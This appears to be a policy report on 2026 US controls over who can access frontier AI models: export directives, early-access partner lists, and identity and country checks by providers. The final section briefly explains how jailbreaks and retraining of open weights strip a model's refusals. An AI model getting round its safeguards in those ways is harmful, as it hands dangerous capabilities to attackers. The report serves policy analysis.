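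Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published figures, that is roughly 750 H100 chips. The rule adds together data centres that share workloads, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get one. The government exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used to choose products for shoppers or posts for social-media users.

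The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand its data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one for the same chips.

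The rule's legal design is more cautious than the June letter's. It places a condition on who will use the chips when they are exported or transferred, which Commerce plainly has the power to control. It doesn't declare that renting a computer over the internet is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote access without entirely overturning it.

Ordinary use of a hosted model falls outside the rule. A Brazilian who asks Claude or ChatGPT a question isn't obtaining hundreds of chips' worth of computing power, and Brazil's place on the list affects chip shipments to Brazil, not Brazilians' accounts. A very large business customer might be a harder case, because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power and its stated purpose includes preventing chips from being used to run advanced models as well as train them. If a Chinese-owned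 company sent enough API requests to keep 1,000 H100s busy, a regulator could argue that it had indirect access to them.

The rule could still affect users indirectly. A local firm in one of the five countries that wants to host open-weight models for its neighbours now needs the US government's permission to buy the best chips. If it cannot get them, its customers may end up using an American cloud company or a slower service.

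### Secrecy, missing criteria and appeals

Companies can at least see from the November rule what the government expects. The rule is public and sets a numerical threshold. Anyone may comment on it until 19 January 2027, although it took effect before the comments came in. Its authorship was unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

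The June letter offered much less. The public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. It set no standard that another developer could use to judge its own models. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which made it harder to tell whether Anthropic's technology or its quarrel with the administration had prompted the order. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. A commentator in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that officials then used "the fastest and least answerable instrument" they had.

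A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence or negotiate, as Anthropic did. The regulations also let it appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau. Lutnick had signed the letter, so an appeal in June would have meant asking the under secretary to overrule his boss.

The department's decisions are also hard to challenge in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets people challenge an agency for acting arbitrarily or failing to explain itself. A challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

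On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court without a live dispute. The government could end any similar case the same way, leaving it unsettled whether these laws authorize such directives.

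Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy against the developer when they lost access to the models.

It is hard to predict how judges would treat a future case. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided federal appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for excluding Anthropic's models from its supply chain. But Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports that the same court ruled partly against the Pentagon because it had given no public rationale for designating a drone maker as a Chinese military company. Neither case arose under export control law.

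A government can be justified in acting quickly and secretly. An ordinary rule takes months to make, but an attacker can get help from a hosted model within minutes. Advance notice of a restriction would give attackers time to use the model before they lose access, just as advance notice of a chip control gives buyers time to stockpile. Publishing the government's evidence for a jailbreak might also teach people how to perform it.

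These reasons support a quick temporary order and some confidentiality towards the public. They don't explain why officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, as the company says they did, when Amazon had already told it about the technique. They also don't explain the lack of general criteria, which officials could publish without describing any particular flaw. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use existing law to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, through 0Y521, a holding category in the regulations for newly controlled items that fit nowhere else.

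Rozenshtein thinks Congress should go further and create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model based on third-party assessment, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

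## Who gets new American models first, and who decides?

The June directive was binding and lasted 18 days. Since then, officials have influenced access mostly through requests. They have asked developers to release new models to a short list of customers first, and to withhold a new model from a foreign partner until American agencies have tested it. These requests build on lists of early users that the companies had already begun to draw up.

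### The companies' own lists

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners ran the model on their own code to repair flaws before attackers found them. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

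That day Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

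Anthropic didn't list the countries, but the Financial Times named fourteen, as quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had left India and Switzerland out of its top group of close allies, so Anthropic was not simply copying that list.

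The government already had some say. Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with US officials before the expansion, and they later argued over members Anthropic had added to a list the administration had approved.

OpenAI launched its own scheme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls it more open than Mythos but still carefully gated. Daybreak has three levels of access. Anyone can use the standard GPT-5.5. People who do security work can apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some of the model's refusals. A smaller group of "trusted defenders" gets a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

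OpenAI illustrates the first two levels with a user who wants working attack code for a published flaw to test a repair. The standard model flags the chat or declines, and the user may see an invitation to join the Trusted Access programme. Approved security firms can build the stronger models into their products, so a customer may benefit from Daybreak without being on any list.

Both schemes were small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Until Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for a general release, someone had to decide who got access first.

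### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. A month earlier, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported that the White House was preparing to control access to the most powerful new models, a large change for an administration that had promised to free AI from government constraints.

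The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

- **A classified test.** Officials measure how good a model is at hacking and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is above it, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
- **A voluntary review.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
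- **A choice of early users.** The developer may work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

As worded, the order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon but poor at hacking would not qualify.

According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

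The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and uses the full 30 days, trusted partners could have it on 1 October. The order sets no limit on how long everyone else then waits.

The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. Its two stated purposes for early access are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under another section, the Department of Homeland Security must help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order doesn't mention foreign governments or companies. A French electricity company could serve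 the stated purposes as well as an American one, but neither has a right to be chosen.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". This claim is hard to reconcile with helping to choose early users. A bank that gets a frontier model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems sooner, and may also be able to use it for ordinary work. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that the order effectively gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

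The order does not give officials a veto over model releases. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that participating developers still control when they release a model to the public. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only the powers that its own section creates. A later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to send an is-informed letter, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not win a lawsuit just by citing section 3(c).

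### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty or so users

OpenAI announced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. OpenAI wrote that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

It is unclear who chose OpenAI's partners. Quartz (2026) described them as government-approved, but OpenAI may have only told officials who was on the list, without asking their permission. In that case OpenAI made the choice itself, whereas officials shared in it if they could remove names.

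Officials had not yet designed the government's framework, which was due by 1 August, so OpenAI was agreeing to an improvised version. Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that OpenAI said a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The company was also working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models, and it did not want this kind of vetting to become the long-term default.

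The preview ended after 13 days, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Anthropic had lost both of its new models for longer. Complying probably hurt OpenAI less than refusing would have, though the public doesn't know what officials would have done if it had refused.

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected more broadly, telling Combs that a few people were coming to control a powerful expressive technology "without democratic transparency and accountability".

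### Gold Eagle and the July reports

The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched in mid-July as Gold Eagle. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may waste effort scanning the same code. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, coordinates the checking, decides which flaws are most urgent and passes information to the people who can fix them.

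The Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system that receives the reports. An official told reporters that the search for flaws would use closed models, including Mythos. The White House's launch announcement (2026) doesn't mention any power to approve a model's users.

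CNBC reported on 17 July that the government's role was much larger. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. CNBC also cited one person as saying that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future Glasswing and Daybreak rollouts.

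A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that companies take part in testing and meetings by choice, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argues that if companies need approval for their partner lists, the government has gained "de facto distribution authority" without legislation or a regulator. The article relies on CNBC's sources, so it doesn't independently confirm their account.

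The official's denial is accurate about the law. After Commerce withdrew its controls on 30 June, no published rule required a developer to get its partner list approved. But the companies' conduct fits CNBC's account better. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which Glasswing partners could return to Mythos 5.

The evidence that Gold Eagle itself approves users is much weaker. It comes from one anonymous source, and official descriptions of the clearinghouse cover only finding and fixing flaws. Officials could easily influence the lists without Gold Eagle.

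### A framework that outsiders cannot read

In August, White House staff met with companies to go through the finished framework for reviewing new models. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and companies that weren't invited did not learn what it contained.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

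During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Developers of less advanced systems would probably be left out.

A developer inside the process can ask officials whether its model qualifies, and the June order lets officials share test results. Other developers have to guess whether their models qualify. The leaked details don't explain how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, so potential users have to guess too.

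The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The programme had no published application form, criteria or deadline. A regional hospital group that wanted to join could ask Anthropic or OpenAI to nominate it, but would have no way to know whether officials had objected.

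On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the government should develop its review process in the open and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

The government has a good reason to keep the test itself secret, since attackers could learn from its questions which weaknesses worry officials most. It is less clear why the rules for choosing partners should be secret. Officials could publish the kinds of organisation they prefer, the security they expect and how to apply without revealing any test questions.

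### The September accord

The administration's next agreement with the industry was public. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light one-page pact.

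The accord is about how companies control their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The long extracts in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) match this description.

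None of these terms covers foreign access. They don't specify who gets a model first, how the government selects trusted partners, or whether a developer may share an unreleased model with an ally. A company could comply with all four layers whether it sold a model only to Americans or to customers in a hundred countries.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it creates no new legal duties. It acknowledges that turning its measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense. But those measures cover safety controls, so a law that copied them would not settle who gets new models first or who decides.

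### What the allies were offered

Foreign governments had raised that question within days of the June directive. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, that week. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to advanced models with American officials, mainly Lutnick, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

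The idea was to admit selected "trusted partners", which one diplomat said could be countries or companies. If Italy qualified as a country, an Italian water utility might get access automatically. If only companies could qualify, the utility would need its own approval, and its government might have no say. The European Union also wanted Mythos to study the model's security implications.

The talks produced no announced agreement on access. On 26 June, Lutnick approved more than 100 trusted partners for Mythos 5, all of them American institutions. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify under the new framework. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

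In September the allies' position seemed to get worse. Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organisations. It did not give the model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Leading developers had voluntarily let the institute test models before release, including Fable 5, which launched in June.

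Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

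That policy need not conflict with the institute's earlier test of Fable 5, because American officials had reportedly tested that model too, possibly first. A request to wait is also different from a ban. But American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while the British testers were still waiting. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

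The administration reversed the request in October, according to the Telegraph. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying the news, said American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

The reversal lets companies share models with British testers but doesn't require them to. It also applies only to testing. An institute that examines a model for a few weeks can warn its government about the dangers, but that doesn't let a British hospital or bank use the model to repair its own software.

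By December 2026, the US government had not publicly named any foreign government as a trusted partner or published a way to become one. Britain had the clearest reported permission, but it covered only testing by a single institute. Private and public organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing before the June directive, but this did not give their governments a status that would carry over to the next model.

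### Orders, requests and why companies comply

The government's actions between June and October differed in legal force, although some had similar effects on users. The table compares what each required of developers.

| Action | Did it legally bind a developer? | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | No; it instructed federal agencies | Set up voluntary review and selection of early users |
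| Directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Yes, with civil and criminal penalties | Required a licence for foreign access to two models |
| Request to OpenAI, June | No | Limited GPT-5.6 to a small group for 13 days |
| Request about British testing, September | No | Asked developers to wait for American tests |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | None stated |

A developer can legally refuse a request, but it still has to consider what officials might do next. When Anthropic did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, the binding letter followed within hours. OpenAI received its request about GPT-5.6 later the same month, and its executives would have been aware of what had happened to Anthropic even without a threat from officials.

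The government is also a customer. WilmerHale expects that terms that start as voluntary may spread into procurement standards, guidance for regulated industries and contracts. If a developer refuses to join the review, a bank or federal agency might later be unable to buy its model. Anthropic had already seen how a dispute could affect government business when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March.

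Developers also benefit from cooperating. They can learn how their models scored on classified tests that they could not run themselves. They can help write the rules for later releases, which OpenAI gave as part of its reason for agreeing. If someone misuses a model after launch, its developer can point out that government experts examined it first.

A company that complies with a request may sometimes agree with it, so compliance doesn't prove coercion. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before the executive order, and OpenAI was staging releases as early as 2019. Mythos 5.1 is a hard case. Anthropic had its own reasons to limit a model with strong hacking skills, but it had also written in June that it intended to include overseas organisations in future Glasswing expansions. Its caution explains why the list was short better than why it included only Americans.

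Government requests suit developers in some ways, since developers can negotiate the terms privately and avoid the penalties attached to an export control. Excluded customers are worse off than they would be under a published order. A company in Madrid that is refused a model under such an order can at least read it and look for a legal challenge. If the developer acted on a private request, the company may never learn that the government was involved, and both the developer and the government can say that the developer chose its own customers.

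## How can a provider tell which tier a user belongs to?

Once somebody has decided who belongs in a tier, a developer or cloud company has to work out which accounts qualify. It can judge only from the request that reaches its server and whatever the customer supplied when opening the account, because it cannot see a user's passport or employer.

### What each check establishes

Suppose a Moroccan engineer living in Lyon signs up for an American model's API. Her request carries an IP address, the number a server needs to send a reply. Databases match these addresses to countries, so the provider can place her in France without asking her. People in a country OpenAI doesn't support get an error when they try to sign up or create an API key, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* However, the address only shows where her traffic joins the public internet,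 which may be an office network or a relay in another country.

When a user pays, the provider gets a billing address. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service need an AWS account and a billing address in a country Anthropic supports, according to AWS's *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?* They must also be in a supported country when they use Claude. Microsoft requires a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells its models.

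A provider may also send a code to her phone. OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* lists twelve countries, including India, Nigeria and Ukraine, where OpenAI can send the code through WhatsApp instead of by text message. Her French number suggests a connection with France, but she could keep it after moving away. The check is more useful for stopping one person from opening many accounts.

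Nothing so far has shown that the engineer is Moroccan, but an identity document might. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which the user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes takes a live selfie. OpenAI runs a similar check that also allows residence permits, but it accepts documents only from countries it supports.

If a user signs up on behalf of an employer, the provider can check the company too. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells applicants to have the company's legal name, address and intended use ready, and possibly a tax or registration number and proof that they are authorized to act for it. OpenAI may compare these details with official records.

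Registration shows that a company exists, but often doesn't show who ultimately controls it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 36 percent of the Singaporean firm, but its two majorities let it control the firm. Anthropic bars organisations under such control, so a check that only multiplied percentages would miss this one. Neither developer's list of what to prepare mentions shareholders, although OpenAI's compliance screening may cover them.

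Finally, a provider can ask what the customer wants the model for. New Claude customers on Bedrock usually fill in a form with their company's name, website, industry and planned use. AWS grants access as soon as they submit it, according to AWS's *Request access to models*, and other accounts in the same organisation inherit the approval. One of Bedrock's connection points doesn't require the form. Since nobody reviews the answers before access begins, the form mostly gives AWS and Anthropic a statement they can hold the customer to later.

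| Check | Tier it can support | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | Country of use | Blocks some travellers; little delay |
| Billing address | Country of use | Excludes people who cannot pay from a supported country |
| Phone number | Country of use, weakly | Links the account to a personal number |
| Identity document | Named individuals; nationality, with some documents | Someone must hold sensitive images; excludes people without accepted papers |
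| Company registration | Listed organisations or those of one country | Paperwork; excludes informal groups |
| Ultimate ownership | Ownership | Slow; may require confidential records |
| Stated purpose | Capability profile | Reveals planned work; slow if anyone verifies it |

A provider does not need a separate check for a tier based on the date of access, because it admits a list of customers first and removes the restriction later.

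### Why country is easier to check than nationality

Every request comes with an IP address, and every paying customer has billing details. A provider can use these to apply a country rule to all its users automatically, with some errors. It would need a document from each user to apply a nationality rule.

Anthropic had a way to collect identity documents before the June directive. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic would require ID for "certain capabilities". But Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company could not have collected and checked documents from all of them in an evening.

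Even a complete set of documents would not have been enough to apply the June letter, which distinguished foreign persons from US persons. A driving licence often doesn't show which group someone is in. Texas, for example, issues licences to citizens and to foreigners living there lawfully. A foreign passport doesn't prove that someone is a foreign person either, because an Indian citizen with a green card is a US person. Anthropic would have needed passports or birth certificates from citizens, green cards from permanent residents and other papers from refugees.

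A rule aimed at particular nationalities would be even harder to apply. The deemed-export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so they would treat an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain as British, despite the Indian passport. When someone's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, and no provider could do that for every new account.

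A user's ID may also come from a country other than the one they live in. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether having a Russian ID would disqualify someone wherever they lived. Under OpenAI's current rules, a Russian living in Belgrade probably could not use a Russian passport, but might pass verification with a Serbian residence permit.

### Users whom the provider never sees

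Now suppose the engineer in Lyon never opens an account. She uses a help-desk application that a German firm built on Claude and runs on a server in Frankfurt. Her request reaches the model from Frankfurt with the firm's credentials, and the firm pays for it. Every check therefore identifies only the firm, not her location or nationality.

A company account causes the same problem on a smaller scale. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the customer, and anyone who has it can send requests. If forty employees in six countries use an internal tool that runs on a single key, the developer sees one customer. Greenberg Traurig warned after the June directive that compliance could cover internal tools and autonomous agents that call a restricted model, as well as people who log in directly.

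Cloud companies may sell through their own resellers, which adds another layer between the provider and the user. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies to resellers as well as direct customers. Google can enforce those terms against a reseller that breaks them, but the terms don't identify the reseller's customers.

Anthropic lets software platforms pass this information along. Its *Create User Profile* explains that a platform can register an end user, or a company to which it resells Claude, and attach the resulting profile to requests. The profile can include a country, the type of customer and the date they signed up. It has no field for nationality, and every field is optional. *User Profiles* warns that the platform supplies these details and "Anthropic does not verify them". A reseller that would lose sales by reporting a customer's real country has a reason not to check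 it carefully.

A platform can also give its customer a link to enrol with Anthropic directly, so that Anthropic no longer has to rely on the platform's claims about the customer. This is practical for a security team that wants special access, but it would be much harder to require of everyone who uses a shop's chatbot.

### The strictest checks in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI check people most thoroughly when they ask for weaker cybersecurity safeguards. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels:

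- **Defense Access** is for security teams and individual researchers. Applicants verify their identity or business and describe their work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and covers up to 75 people. They must attest to background checks and supply evidence such as a testing accreditation. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
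- **Specialized Access** covers up to 25 people who test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no deadline.

The programme now includes Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use at first. None of the published requirements concerns citizenship. Anthropic does not explain what the government contributes to its reviews for Specialized Access, or whether officials can reject an applicant.

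These checks favour established firms. To get Red Team Access, a testing company without a recognised credential, such as credit for finding a published flaw, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent client work. A company founded six months ago can therefore qualify only if it already has such a credential.

Anthropic deals with shared accounts by limiting who can use them. In the two higher levels, only members of the team named in the application may have access, and administrators must turn off ordinary API keys. A firm needs separate approval to use the programme's models for its clients. It can get approval for a service in which its own staff run the model and send clients finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

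OpenAI has similar rules for Daybreak. It considers an applicant's identity, trustworthiness and intended use. Individuals can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. The programme bars resale and any use by outside customers, and signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Such rules are workable because the groups are small and their members complete the paperwork to get something they want. A rule covering every user of a general-purpose model has neither advantage.

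Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, put the one-time cost of a basic identity check at under $2 per user. He expected such checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators, and he proposed requiring them only for sensitive topics. He estimated that even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85 percent of queries would be affected. A nationality tier, by contrast, would require checking all users, whatever they ask about.

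The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. Wybitul warned that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the ID images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, but it may have to disclose it under a valid legal demand. It also requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An investigator with both sets of records could learn who a user is and what they recently asked.

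Automated checks also reject legitimate users. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who was locked out after software misread a document. Support staff said they could not allow another attempt. Under OpenAI's newer instructions, retries or appeals may be possible in some cases, but manual overrides are still not.

### What a small error rate does at scale

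In a hypothetical case, a new rule bars 300,000 of a model's 1,000,000 users. The provider's check catches 99 percent of barred users and wrongly blocks 2 percent of everyone else.

| | Admitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 barred users | 3,000 | 297,000 |
| 700,000 permitted users | 686,000 | 14,000 |

Changing the check to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose the provider lets everyone who fails try again, and the errors on the two attempts are independent. The number of permitted users shut out falls from 14,000 to 280, but the number of barred users admitted rises from 3,000 to 5,970. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because software that misreads a document once will often misread it again.

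Under an export control, each of the 3,000 barred users could count as a separate unlicensed export. American export law allows civil penalties even for unintentional violations. The provider therefore has to weigh its earnings from 686,000 legitimate users against the penalties it might pay for the 3,000 barred ones.

Let *v* be the provider's profit from each permitted user while the rule lasts, and let *p* be the expected penalty for each barred user it admits, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Staying open earns 686,000*v* and costs 3,000*p*. Shutting down earns and costs nothing, so it is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 229*v*. If the provider makes $10 from each permitted user over a few weeks, an expected penalty of $2,300 per barred user is enough to justify a shutdown.

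Anthropic's position on 12 June was worse than this because it had no nationality check ready. A shutdown also harmed it less than it would a single-product company, since customers could still use its older models. Suspending both models for everyone was therefore reasonable. If a restriction were going to last for years, *v* would be much larger, and the provider would have more reason to build a proper check.

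### How much leakage a tier can bear

People get around country rules by making their traffic appear to come from another country, or by buying access through an intermediary. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. It notes that brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the spyware trade grow despite export controls, and it recommends several layers of control, including checks on who accesses frontier models through the cloud.

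How much a leak matters depends on the tier's purpose. If a government wants to keep a hacking tool from a foreign intelligence service, even one working account may be too many. The 3,000 barred users who get past the check in the example would also be disproportionately well funded and determined. An intelligence service can pay for convincing documents and a front company, while a student who fails the check will probably give up. Because the check works worst against the users who worry the government most, the provider also has to watch for suspicious use after admitting people.

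Distillation requires many answers. A provider trying to prevent it can tolerate many small leaks if it limits how many answers each account can get and looks for accounts that act together. One big customer with a hidden owner could do more damage than thousands of individuals, so it makes sense to investigate the ownership of large accounts first.

During a staged release, a leak to an ordinary business does little harm because the business would get the model within weeks anyway. A leak to an attacker is more serious because it shortens the time defenders have for repairs.

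Leakage matters least when a tier's aim is commercial or diplomatic. A government that wants to stop another country's industries from building on a model can succeed even if several percent of users there gain access. A bank, for example, is unlikely to run its payment systems on an account that it obtained under a false address and could lose at any moment.

An export control doesn't automatically make these distinctions. The June letter required a licence for a tourist's question as well as a military agency's. A government that wanted a narrower effect could promise not to penalise providers that carry out specified checks in good faith. That would lower the expected penalty in the example, so a provider could afford to keep serving the users the rule permits.

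## Can one model give different users different capabilities?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered one model to the public as Fable 5 and to approved organisations as Mythos 5. Both versions have dangerous abilities in their weights, such as writing attack code, and differ only in their safeguards. Other designs try to remove such abilities for some users and keep them for others.

A model may fail to help with a task, such as writing attack code, because it has learned to refuse or because it never learned how to do it. An attacker may find a prompt that gets past a refusal, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A prompt can't extract knowledge that the model lacks, though a capable model may work some of it out.

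Researchers can tell these cases apart by briefly training the model on the missing subject. If the ability comes back after a few examples, the model had it all along. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) for this training, compared with about 40 million on each restricted subject in the full training data for their main experiment. They expect that with much more training, even a model that had never seen the subject would learn some of it, so the test measures how much training an attacker would need to restore the ability.

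### Separate models for separate users

The most direct design is to train a separate model for each group of users and leave out of its training data whatever that group should not have, which is called data filtering. If a developer filters out every virology paper, a jailbreak cannot extract what those papers would have taught the model. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the gold standard for access control, and cite earlier work in which filtered models resisted retraining. The method depends on accurate labels, because the model will learn from any virology paper that the filter misses.

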